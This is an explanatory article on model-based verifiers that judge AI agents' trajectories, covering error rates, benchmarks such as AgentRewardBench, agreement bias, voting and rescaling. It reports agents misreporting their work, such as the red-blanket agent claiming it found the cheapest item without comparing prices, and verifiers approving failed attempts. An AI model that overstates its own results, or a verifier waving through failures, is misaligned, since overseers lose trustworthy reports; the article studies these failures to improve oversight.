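# Model-based verifiers for AI agents: benchmarking, behaviour cloning, self-improvement and online supervision, and how the verifier's errors spread

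## What model-based verifiers are and how their errors are counted

A model-based verifier is a language model, or a vision-language model that also reads images, that examines the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and judges whether it succeeded. The agents click through websites, edit files on a desktop, operate phones or move robot arms. Their developers need to know which attempts succeeded so they can report how good an agent is and improve it, but human checkers are too slow and expensive to review every attempt. Since about 2024, researchers have used models for much of this checking. The models make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on its kind and on how the developer uses the verdict.

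*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. An agent on a simulated shopping site had to buy the cheapest deodorant in the "Deodorants & Antiperspirants" category with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. It didn't compare prices or check out, so it bought nothing. The verifier received the task and the sequence of screenshots, each paired with the agent's next action, and had to choose between success, partial success and failure. It returned "success", explaining in a few lines that the agent had put the cheapest matching deodorant in the cart and completed every necessary step. A verifier given an older prompt also returned "success", even though that prompt warns that an agent asked for a shop's top-searched items has probably failed if it never ordered them.

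Attempts of this kind are also common in office software. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions edits that appear on screen but that the agent never saved, operations that fail without a visible warning, and agents that report completion after doing only part of the job.

### Agents, trajectories and verifiers

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions in an environment such as a browser, a desktop or a robot. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the text structure of a web page, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training the agent means changing that rule. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. It contains the observations and actions in order (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on to the last observation) and the final answer if the agent gave one.

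In the simplest case, a verifier is a function V(q, τ) that takes a task q and a trajectory τ and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, start from this definition but argue that a verifier should return a score for how well the agent carried out the steps, a separate yes or no on whether the user got what they asked for, and a diagnosis of what went wrong. Other verifiers write feedback for the agent, or abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Counting errors requires only the yes or no.

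Verifiers also differ in how much of the trajectory they read. Rosset and colleagues compare two widely used designs. The WebVoyager evaluator reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge reads the full list of actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but leaves out the final answer, which the agent may have made up. Some verifiers read only the last screenshot. In the deodorant case, a last screenshot of the cart would have been poor evidence, because only the earlier steps show that the agent didn't compare prices.

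Researchers count a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels. A reference label is a judgement of the same trajectory, made by human annotators or by a script written for that task. Rosset and colleagues asked their annotators to judge whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

### Why a script cannot do the job

For some tasks, a script can check whether the agent succeeded. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks on offline copies of websites, pairs each instruction with a handwritten test, which may look up an element of a page and compare it with a stored value. The test's author must know the right answer in advance, and the script must be able to read the environment's internal state. Neither condition is met by a live online shop or by a phone app whose maker gives no access to its data.

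The harder obstacle is that many instructions don't define success. Andrade and colleagues give the example of a request for the least expensive opaque phone case, which doesn't specify whether the agent must sort by price or how opaque the case must be. A person can usually recognise a good result without being able to write down a rule for it.

Models can write the scripts themselves, which helps when an application has no checker. But a generated script can check only the state it can access, and it may query state that does not show whether the task succeeded. In tests by Sun and colleagues on three benchmarks of phone, desktop and scientific software, model-written checkers accepted between 17% and 26% of failed attempts.

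Handwritten scripts also make errors. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judgements of web agents with those of experts. Scripts consistently gave lower success rates than the experts did, while a model judge mostly gave higher ones. On the same trajectories, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports an average gap of 9.8% between scripted and human success rates. A reference label is therefore usually a better judgement than the verifier's, but it is not always correct.

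### One evaluator for measuring and improving

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (April 2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues used model-based verifiers both to measure and to improve web and phone agents. They built two kinds. In the first, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, read the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot and returned its reasoning and a verdict. In the second, a smaller vision-language model described the screenshot, and a text-only model (GPT-4 or the openly available Mixtral) judged from the description. They withheld the user's instruction from the describing model because, when given it, the model tended to report page elements that would have suited the task but were not on the screen.

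On WebArena, the evaluators agreed with the benchmark's own tests on 74.4% to 82.1% of trajectories. On 120 Android tasks, they agreed with human judges 89.8% to 92.9% of the time. The baseline, an off-the-shelf open model, reached 68.0% and 70.2% respectively. All three evaluators also ranked the four Android policies, one of which was a set of human demonstrations, in the same order of success as the human judges did. This is a weak test of ranking, because four policies give only six pairs to compare.

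On WebArena, the agent under test succeeded on 14.4% of tasks, so a verifier that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the tests on about 85.6% of them, more than the best evaluator did. High agreement therefore does not prove that a verifier can tell successes from failures. The improvement in agents that used the verdicts is better evidence that the verdicts were informative. Pan and colleagues trained an iPhone agent on steps that their evaluator approved and let a web agent retry after a negative verdict, and both agents improved. The models date from early 2024 and the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the practice of using one verifier for both purposes has lasted.

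### Four uses

Three of the main uses take a judgement after the attempt is over:

- In benchmarking, the developer counts the attempts that the verifier accepts and reports the share as the agent's success rate.
- In filtered behaviour cloning, the developer trains an agent to imitate only the trajectories that the verifier accepted.
- In self-improvement, the verdict goes back to the agent that made the attempt, which either tries the task again with the verdict in view or goes through further training on it.

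In the fourth use, online supervision, the verifier checks the agent during the attempt, as it works or when it declares itself finished, and can send it back with feedback or stop it. Sun and colleagues use "online" differently, for a verifier that inspects the live machine after the agent's attempt has ended.

### The two-by-two table

A correct verdict is a true positive if the verifier accepts a successful attempt and a true negative if it rejects a failed one. An incorrect verdict is a false positive if the verifier accepts a failed attempt, as with the deodorant, and a false negative if it rejects a successful one.

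The table below fills in these four cells for 100 attempts by an agent whose true success rate s is 0.47. The verifier is lenient and accepts 90% of real successes but rejects only 47% of real failures. The entries are expected counts, so they can include decimals.

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 42.3 (true positives) | 28.1 (false positives) | 70.4 |
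| Verifier rejects | 4.7 (false negatives) | 24.9 (true negatives) | 29.6 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

Each rate is one cell or total divided by another. The next table gives the rates for the lenient verifier and a stricter one on the same 100 attempts. The stricter verifier accepts 84% of real successes and rejects 71% of real failures. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the four counts.

| Rate | Definition | Lenient | Stricter |
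|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 1 − TPR | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 1 − TNR | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Share accepted, p | (TP + FP) / all attempts | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all attempts | 0.67 | 0.77 |
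| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Youden's J measures how well the verifier separates successes from failures. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts attempts at random, or accepts all or none of them, has a J of 0 because it accepts successes and failures at the same rate.

Accuracy combines the two kinds of error into one number. The lenient verifier is wrong on about 33 attempts in 100, and 28 of those are failures that it accepted. A hypothetical verifier with a TNR of 0.90 and a TPR of 0.415 would also have 67% accuracy on the same attempts, but it would accept only about 5 failures and reject 27 or 28 successes. A developer who wanted clean training examples and had attempts to spare would much prefer the second verifier, but couldn't tell from accuracy alone which one to choose.

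Recall is worse as a single figure because it leaves out failed attempts. The lenient verifier has higher recall than the stricter one (0.90 versus 0.84) but accepts 28 failures, compared with 15. Accepted failures do harm in all four uses. They raise the benchmark score, enter the training set as examples to imitate, end retries too early, and leave an agent uncorrected when it goes wrong mid-task. False negatives also do harm, such as by sending an agent back to redo a finished task, but recall at least measures them.

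Quoting both figures does not fully cure this. Andrade and colleagues warn that a verifier with about 97% recall and 70% accuracy can still accept roughly half of all failed attempts. Whether it does depends on the agent's success rate, since

accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR.

Those two figures imply that the verifier accepts 54% of failures if s is 0.47, but 38% if s is 0.22. A reader who does not know s therefore cannot calculate the false positive rate from them.

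Precision moves with the success rate as well, even if the verifier itself stays the same:

precision = TPR × s / (TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)).

The lenient verifier's precision is 0.60 when the agent succeeds on 47% of tasks and 0.32 when it succeeds on 22%. Weaker agents fail more often, which creates more chances for a false positive. The results of Sun and colleagues include an example. Their single-pass model judge had nearly the same accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks (73.4%), as on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software (71.6%). But its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and only 42.9% on ScienceBoard, where most of the attempts it accepted were failures. TPR and TNR do not depend directly on the agent's success rate, although they can also change when a different agent makes different, perhaps less obvious, mistakes.

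The lenient and stricter profiles were measured in an experiment, and the worked examples that follow use both. They come from Andrade and colleagues, who used two prompting methods to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge one agent's attempts at the 910 web tasks in the VisualWebArena benchmark. (The paper reports 65% accuracy for the lenient verifier, but its published rates and formula give the 67% in the table.) GPT-5 with ordinary prompting came close to the stricter profile on the same attempts, with a TPR of 0.83 and a TNR of 0.71.

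Newer verifiers accept fewer failures than the lenient profile. The single-pass judge of Sun and colleagues, which ran on a Gemini 3 model, accepted 15% to 28% of failures, depending on the benchmark, but only 60% to 75% of successes. Its J therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.54, about the range that the two profiles span. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and agents differ, but much of the drop in false positives seems to have come from the judge rejecting more often overall.

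## Measuring a verifier against human judgement

A developer measures a verifier against human labels in four steps:

1. Draw trajectories from the agents and tasks that the verifier will face.
2. Write down what counts as success.
3. Have at least two people label each trajectory without seeing the verifier's verdict.
4. Report TPR and TNR separately, each with a confidence interval.

### Drawing the trajectories

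A verifier's error rates are specific to the agents and tasks they were measured on. A verifier that detects when a web agent is stuck in a loop may still miss that an agent never saved a spreadsheet edit.

*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 trajectories covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (which uses the live web), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (which use office workflow software). The agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.3 was not run on VisualWebArena because it can't read images.

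None of the 12 model-based verifiers in the study reached 70% precision overall. The best was GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The paper concludes that such verifiers are not yet reliable enough to measure agents or to select training data.

That conclusion depends heavily on how often the agents succeeded. Experts judged only about 27% of the trajectories successful, and at that success rate the published precision and recall imply that the GPT-4o verifier accepted about 13% of failures. With the same error rates and an agent that succeeds on 47% of tasks, the verifier's precision would be about 85%.

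The 13% may be too favourable, since weak agents can make a verifier seem more accurate than it is. Rosset and colleagues report that 663 of the 946 failures in the collection came from runs that used up their allowed steps. These are probably easier to reject than runs in which the agent stops and reports success.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of successes and failures in *AJ-Bench*. Its 516 trajectories come from 155 tasks in web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software. For each data task, they kept up to three successes and three failures. For office tasks, they favoured long successes and short failures so that a verifier couldn't use length as a clue. The benchmark also lets verifiers use tools, for example to search the web, query a database or inspect the machine as the agent left it.

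Shi and colleagues score verifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Giving verifiers tools raised average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, the best verifier without tools, scored 75.1, which is still higher than GPT-5 mini with tools.

F1 ignores true negatives, however, so it is a poor measure of how well a verifier rejects failed attempts. If half the attempts in a set are successes, a verifier that accepts every attempt has an F1 of 67. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.5 on the file tasks and 67.3 on the database tasks, both nearly balanced sets. It may have rejected many failures and missed some successes, or accepted almost everything. Separate true positive and true negative rates would show which.

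### Writing down what counts as success

Two careful annotators can disagree about an attempt because they apply different criteria for success. For example, if a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, whether that counts as a success has to be decided in advance.

Rosset and colleagues wrote such decisions down for CUAVerifierBench, the labelled collection they built to test verifiers. Their annotators label outcome and process separately. For the outcome, the guidelines describe what a reasonable user would accept. Such a user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, and the OpenTable booking unless the request made the platform essential, but would object to an unrequested warranty in the order. For the process label, annotators allow for obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but then meets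 a login wall it has no credentials for can earn full process credit, even though the outcome counts as a failure.

*AgentRewardBench* had annotators judge separately whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. An agent that bought the requested item and an extra one could therefore be recorded as successful with a side effect, whereas it would have failed under the rules of CUAVerifierBench.

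The verifiers were far worse at detecting side effects than at judging success. GPT-4o, reading the text version of the page, flagged 91.7% of the trajectories in which experts saw a side effect, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. A developer who wants side effects to count as failures therefore has to test the verifier on them separately, because a verifier that judges success well may still judge side effects badly.

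### Labelling each trajectory twice

Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the trajectories in *AgentRewardBench*, using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. They discussed ambiguous cases until they settled on a label. A second annotator independently labelled only GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. The consistency of the labels for the other agents and benchmarks is unknown.

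CUAVerifierBench has two parts, both made up of trajectories from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft. Microsoft experts labelled the 140 trajectories in the internal part. Rosset and colleagues used this part repeatedly while developing their verifier, so the verifier's scores on it are likely to be somewhat inflated. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106 trajectories, which are a fairer test.

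The outside annotators first practised on ten trajectories with known answers. At least two people then labelled each trajectory, and a third broke ties. In the first stage, the annotators saw the criteria the verifier had written for the task but not its scores. In the second stage, they read its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

Before seeing the verdict, pairs of annotators agreed on 79.6% of outcomes and 72.8% of process judgements. Process is harder to label because annotators must judge whether each step was reasonable, as well as where the agent ended up.

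### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement are hard to interpret, because two judges who both say "success" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two judges agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "success" verdicts but handed them out at random. For a verifier that accepts a share p of attempts, compared with labels that put the success rate at s,

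p_e = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose the lenient verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.47, judges 100 attempts by a strong agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks. The expected counts are:

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 81.0 | 5.3 | 86.3 |
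| Verifier rejects | 9.0 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The verifier agrees with the labels on 85.7% of attempts, but it accepts more than half of the failures. A verifier that approved everything would agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.863 + 0.1 × 0.137 = 0.790, so kappa is (0.857 − 0.790) / (1 − 0.790), or about 0.32. When the same verifier judges an agent with a 47% success rate, raw agreement is only 67% but kappa is 0.36. The verifier is equally good in both cases, and raw agreement is higher in the first only because more of the attempts succeeded.

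*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) provides a real example with the opposite imbalance. It audits a simple rule, not a model-based verifier, that reads an agent's record and reports whether the agent re-checked a calculator's result. The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 records (82.7%), but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer found a re-check in just six records. The rule found four of those and reported 12 others where the reviewer saw none. Always answering "no re-check" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 records.

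Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label a random sample of 40 records without seeing any existing labels. The kappa between them on this question was also 0.29. When people agree this little, a low score for an automatic judge may mean that the question is unclear and that the guidelines need work before the score can be used as evidence against the judge.

Kappa is a useful addition to TPR and TNR but can't replace them, because it depends on the success rate, as the lenient verifier shows, and doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. It can also fall while raw agreement rises. In CUAVerifierBench, agreement between annotators on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after they had read the verifier's reasoning, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. They had labelled more attempts as failures, which raised chance agreement from about 0.53 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues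 describe the change as a slight improvement, but only the raw agreement improved.

### When the reference label is wrong

When a reference label is wrong, a verifier that judged the attempt correctly is marked wrong. The effect can be large. In *AgentRewardBench*, the scripts that come with VisualWebArena recognised only 58% of the attempts that experts judged successful. Scripts often reject a good answer because of its wording. One WebArena script accepts only "Acadia National Park" and fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence.

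The published percentages for VisualWebArena are consistent with 276 attempts, of which the experts accepted 79, the scripts accepted 54, and both accepted 46. If a verifier always agreed with the experts, measuring it against the scripts would give a false positive rate of 15% (33 of 222 failures accepted) and suggest that it missed 15% of successes, though none of these would be real errors.

Such mistakes can also change which agent looks better. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o according to the scripts (29.5% to 25.6%), but lower according to the experts (33.3% to 42.3%).

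Andrade and colleagues repaired the VisualWebArena scripts before using them as a reference. They fixed only unambiguous faults: errors in how the scripts read text, requirements that didn't match the task, and wrong stored answers. They report near-perfect agreement between the repaired scripts and the labels that other researchers had assigned to trajectories by hand. The lenient and stricter profiles are based on the repaired scripts, so the original faults should have little effect on them.

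Expert labels are also open to dispute. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that *AgentRewardBench* labels as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. The expert therefore disputed 27% of the labelled successes, which corresponds to a precision of 73% for the labels, although the paper calls the 27% a false positive rate. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the disputed share runs from about 14% to 44%. The expert looked only at labelled successes, so could not find any real successes mislabelled as failures.

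Some of these disputes may be plain errors. In the one example the paper prints, the user asked for an item whose image is a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one whose image shows a mobile screen, which anyone can check by looking at the picture. Others may come from the different definitions of success. The expert applied Microsoft's guidelines, which count an unrequested extra as a failure, so when the agent adds one, both labels can be right by their own rules.

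Errors need to be corrected, but when the verifier and the labels define success differently, the developer has to choose a definition based on what the agent is meant to do. For example, a shop that lets an agent spend customers' money should treat unrequested purchases as failures and measure its verifier against labels that do the same. If the labels use a looser definition, a verifier that correctly enforces the shop's policy will seem to reject too many successes.

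### Corrected or swayed

When the outside annotators of CUAVerifierBench read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts. Of the 34 changes, 33 agreed with the verifier, with 31 going from success to failure and two going to success. The other change went against the verifier.

These changes lowered the agent's success rate from 27% to 16%. The published rates fit 29 accepted trajectories out of 106 before the annotators saw the reasoning and 17 afterwards. The verifier's verdicts stayed the same, but its measured TPR rose from 38% to 65% and its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

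There is good evidence that some of the changes were corrections. One annotator described accepting a run in which the agent found the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never returned the list. In another run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, but chose one even though the results showed a cheaper listing. The annotator had given credit for a sensible-looking search and missed that the final choice was wrong. Anyone with the trajectory can check both errors.

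But the experiment can't show how many changes were of this kind. People often defer to a confident written argument, and in the second stage the annotators had to say whether they agreed with one. Learning and deference could both explain why 33 of the 34 changes went the verifier's way. Before the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they accepted 18 trajectories that it rejected and rejected only 4 that it accepted, so most opportunities to move towards the verifier meant changing from success to failure. The annotators did not always defer, since after seeing the reasoning they still accepted 6 trajectories that the verifier had rejected.

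Two further tests would help. New annotators could decide the disputed cases from the screenshots, without knowing which side the verifier took. The researchers could also slip in false criticisms and count how often annotators accept them.

Until someone runs such tests, the labels annotators gave before seeing the verifier's reasoning are the safer basis for a headline figure, with the later labels reported beside them. Rosset and colleagues instead use the later labels for their main comparison on the outside set. This favours their verifier over its rivals, because the annotators never read the rivals' reasoning. Their claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other also depends on this choice. The verifier's kappa is about 0.6 on the later labels, against 0.53 between annotators, but only 0.39 on the earlier labels, against 0.57 between annotators.

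### How many labels are enough

To estimate a rate r to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

labelled cases. For a false positive rate near 0.20 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05², or about 246. Those must be 246 failures, because successes contain no information about the false positive rate. The number of attempts to label therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds.

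| Rate to estimate within 5 points | Labelled cases needed | Attempts needed if s = 0.47 | Attempts needed if s = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.20 | 246 failures | 465 | 316 |
| FPR of 0.53 (lenient) | 383 failures | 723 | 492 |
| FPR of 0.29 (stricter) | 317 failures | 599 | 407 |
| TPR of 0.90 (lenient) | 139 successes | 296 | 632 |
| TPR of 0.84 (stricter) | 207 successes | 441 | 941 |

It takes many attempts to collect enough successes from a weak agent or enough failures from a strong one. At a success rate of 0.90, for example, finding 246 failures would take about 2,460 attempts. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples every number in the table.

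By this standard, the published test sets are small. After the annotators of CUAVerifierBench had revised their verdicts, only 17 of the 106 outside trajectories counted as successes. The verifier accepted 11 of them, and the 95% interval for its TPR runs from 41% to 83%. The interval for its false positive rate, from 4 errors in 89 failures, runs from about 2% to 11%. These figures use the Wilson interval, a standard method that works better than the simple formula for rates so close to zero. A verifier that makes no errors on n failures could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 failures.

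The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Attempts at the same task are not, because they share its difficulties, and the 1,302 trajectories of *AgentRewardBench* come from only 351 tasks. One solution is to resample the tasks many times, keeping all attempts at a task together, and measure how much the rate varies between samples. Adeniji and colleagues did this with their arithmetic questions, each of which their agents had attempted twice.

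The verifier's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. With identical prompts, the kappa of Rosset and colleagues' verifier ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on the internal set, partly because the verifier wrote new criteria for each task on every run. A developer who compares two versions of a verifier by running each once could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

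## Why model-based verifiers accept too many failed attempts

Agreement bias is the tendency of model-based verifiers to approve flawed agent behaviour. The lenient profile, which accepts 53% of failed attempts, comes from one model judging one agent's attempts at web tasks. Andrade and colleagues repeated the measurement with many other models and found that all of them showed agreement bias, some far more than others.

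### Measuring the lean

The study used about 1,300 trajectories. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 47% of the time on the 910 web tasks of VisualWebArena, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, succeeded 22% of the time on the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld. As in the deodorant case, each verifier could return "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as acceptance. The paper mentions more than 13 model families, and its main table lists 14 configurations of models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, all from 2025 or earlier.

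For each attempt i, the error dᵢ is the verifier's verdict minus the reference label. It is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct verdict. Two numbers summarise the errors over n attempts:

bias = (1/n) × Σᵢ dᵢ

skew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |dᵢ + dⱼ|

If a is the share of attempts that are false positives and b the share that are false negatives, the bias is a − b, which equals p − s, the accepted share minus the true success rate. The skew measures how lopsided the errors are, and its formula reduces to (a − b)² / (a + b − 2ab). It is 0 when the two kinds of error are equally common, and equals a when there are no false negatives.

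When the success rate s is 0.47, the lenient verifier makes 28.1 false positives and 4.7 false negatives per 100 attempts, so its bias is 0.23 and its skew is 0.18. The paper reports 0.26 and 0.21, which would fit a success rate closer to 0.43.

The next table shows a weak, a middling and a strong verifier. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Verifier model | TPR | TNR | Bias | Skew | TNR, web only | TNR, desktop only |
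|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 31 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 27 | 24 | 47 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 8 | 4 | 71 | 86 |

The combined TNRs match a plain average of the two environments, so the smaller desktop set counts as much as the web set. GPT-5 accepted fewer failures than GPT-4.1 Mini (22% against 60%) but rejected more successes (14% against 4%).

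All 14 configurations had a positive bias, but this is weak evidence that the verifiers favour accepting, because the bias also depends on how often the agent fails. On the desktop tasks, GPT-5 accepted 14% of failures and rejected 10% of successes. These rates are close to balanced, yet its bias was +9 points because failures outnumbered successes by more than three to one. If the agent had succeeded on 78% of tasks, the same error rates would have produced a bias of about −5 points. The gap between the two error rates is better evidence, and it is very large for the weaker models and small for GPT-5.

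Poor prompting is unlikely to explain why the verifiers accept too many failed attempts. On the VisualWebArena part of *AgentRewardBench*, the study's ordinary verifier reached 80% precision when it ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 75% for WebJudge.

### Reasoning that defends the wrong verdict

On the web tasks, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step before answering raised its TNR only from 44% to 47%. Turning on the model's extended thinking raised it to 55%.

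The verifiers' written reasoning helps to explain the small gain. In one task, the user wanted the least expensive red blanket. The agent searched for "red blanket", put the first result in the cart and reported that it had found the cheapest. The ordinary verifier wrote that the agent had identified the least expensive blanket, although the agent had compared no prices. A second verifier, using the older prompt from Pan and colleagues, wrote that the agent had not compared prices and that its claim was misleading, but still accepted the attempt because there was a red blanket in the cart.

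In another task, the agent had to give the location of an item whose picture contained a Black Friday logo. It answered on its first step, without opening the product page. The verifier approved the answer, writing that the location appeared on that page. The answer happened to match the stored one, so the script counted the attempt as a success and the verifier's verdict as correct. Cases like this suggest that the study understates how readily verifiers approve unsupported work, because it counts some of these approvals as true positives.

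### Why voting does not help

Majority voting, a common way to make a model's answers more reliable, did little to help verifiers reject failed attempts when Andrade and colleagues tested it. They sampled eight verdicts on each trajectory and took the most frequent. On the web tasks, this raised the TNR from 47% to 48% and the TPR from 90% to 92%. On the desktop tasks, the TNR fell from 63% to 62%.

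Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If a verifier is right with probability q on each of three independent votes, the majority is right with probability

3q² − 2q³.

On successful web attempts, 91% of the sampled verdicts were correct, so voting would raise accuracy to 98% if the votes were independent (q = 0.91). On failed web attempts, only 48% were correct, and the same calculation gives 47% (q = 0.48). Voting would therefore make the verifier approve successful attempts more reliably but would not help it reject failed ones. Real votes from one model are not independent, because the model tends to repeat its verdict on the same attempt. This is probably why the measured changes were even smaller.

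Using different models as voters is a more promising idea, but their mistakes overlap too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5. The overlap was greater among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. A survey of 58 studies on automatic rewards for training language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cites a result in which nine frontier judges were worth about two votes. Votes from a single family add almost nothing: *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of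 Qwen3 models on a test of general judging. None of these results comes from agent trajectories.

Mixed groups of judges help in some settings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different models had 35% to 37% less bias on average than single judges when rating the sentiment and toxicity of text. Averaging reduces bias when judges err in opposite directions, so it helps little if they all err towards approval, as all the 2025 models did on agent trajectories.

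A developer can also let a minority of judges veto an output. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested this on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by school pupils, where the models recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. The veto worked better than majority voting, but it could not solve the problem because at least some judges must still detect the error.

### Why rescaling fails and a yes-or-no scale makes things worse

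A verifier can give a confidence score from 1 to 10 instead of a label, and the developer can correct the scores against known labels. Andrade and colleagues tried this on the web tasks with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns each score into a probability of success. They fitted the curve on 605 labelled trajectories, chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's J and tested the result on the remaining 305. The TNR rose from 37% to 40%, and the TPR stayed at 92%.

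Most of the scores (74%) were between 0.9 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. Platt scaling keeps different scores in the same order and gives the same probability to every attempt with the same score. If a failure and a success get the same score, no later adjustment of the scores can separate them.

After rescaling, those 74% of attempts had a predicted probability of success between 0.5 and 0.6. This is about right, because with a success rate of 47%, the original error rates imply that about 56% of the accepted attempts were real successes. Rescaling corrected the verifier's overconfidence, so a top score now meant only a slightly better than even chance of success, but the developer still couldn't tell which attempts to reject.

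Rescaling does help when the signal is finer. When the researchers replaced the stated confidence with the share of eight sampled verdicts that said "success", Platt scaling raised the TNR from 41% to 68% and lowered the TPR from 92% to 77%, so J rose from 0.33 to 0.45. Failed attempts evidently received fewer approving votes than successful ones, even among attempts that most votes approved, and a majority vote discards that difference. The paper warns that a poorly chosen cut-off can eliminate the gain, but J was still 0.41 and 0.43 with its two alternative cut-offs. The greater obstacles are that the method needs eight verdicts per attempt and hundreds of good labels from the same kind of task.

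The choice of labels also matters. When the verifier could answer only "success" or "failure", its TNR on the web tasks was 36%. Adding "partial success" as a third option raised the TNR to 47% and left the TPR at 90%. Partial success counts as a rejection, so the verifier can reject a flawed attempt without calling it a failure. On the desktop tasks, the TNR differed by only two points.

The verifier's verdicts clustered at the favourable end across 28 scoring templates, which included number scales, true-or-false statements, and versions with the options reordered or reworded. It rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it, and using more than three levels on a scale did not clearly help further. On average across the templates, it judged 70% of attempts successful. The paper compares this with an expected 57%, but the tested agents succeeded on only 47% and 22% of their tasks,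 so the true gap is probably larger.

### Stronger agents, weaker verifiers and longer runs

Andrade and colleagues tested five pairings of agent and verifier on the same web tasks to separate the agent's strength from the verifier's. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Verifier | Agent | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 47% | 0.37 |
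| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 63% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 93% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 85% | 42% | 0.27 |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier, replacing the weaker agents with the strongest one lowered the share of failures it correctly rejected (the TNR) by 16 points. Switching to the older verifier while keeping the strongest agent lowered the TNR by another 19 points. In the worst pairing, a weak verifier accepted 72% of a strong agent's failures.

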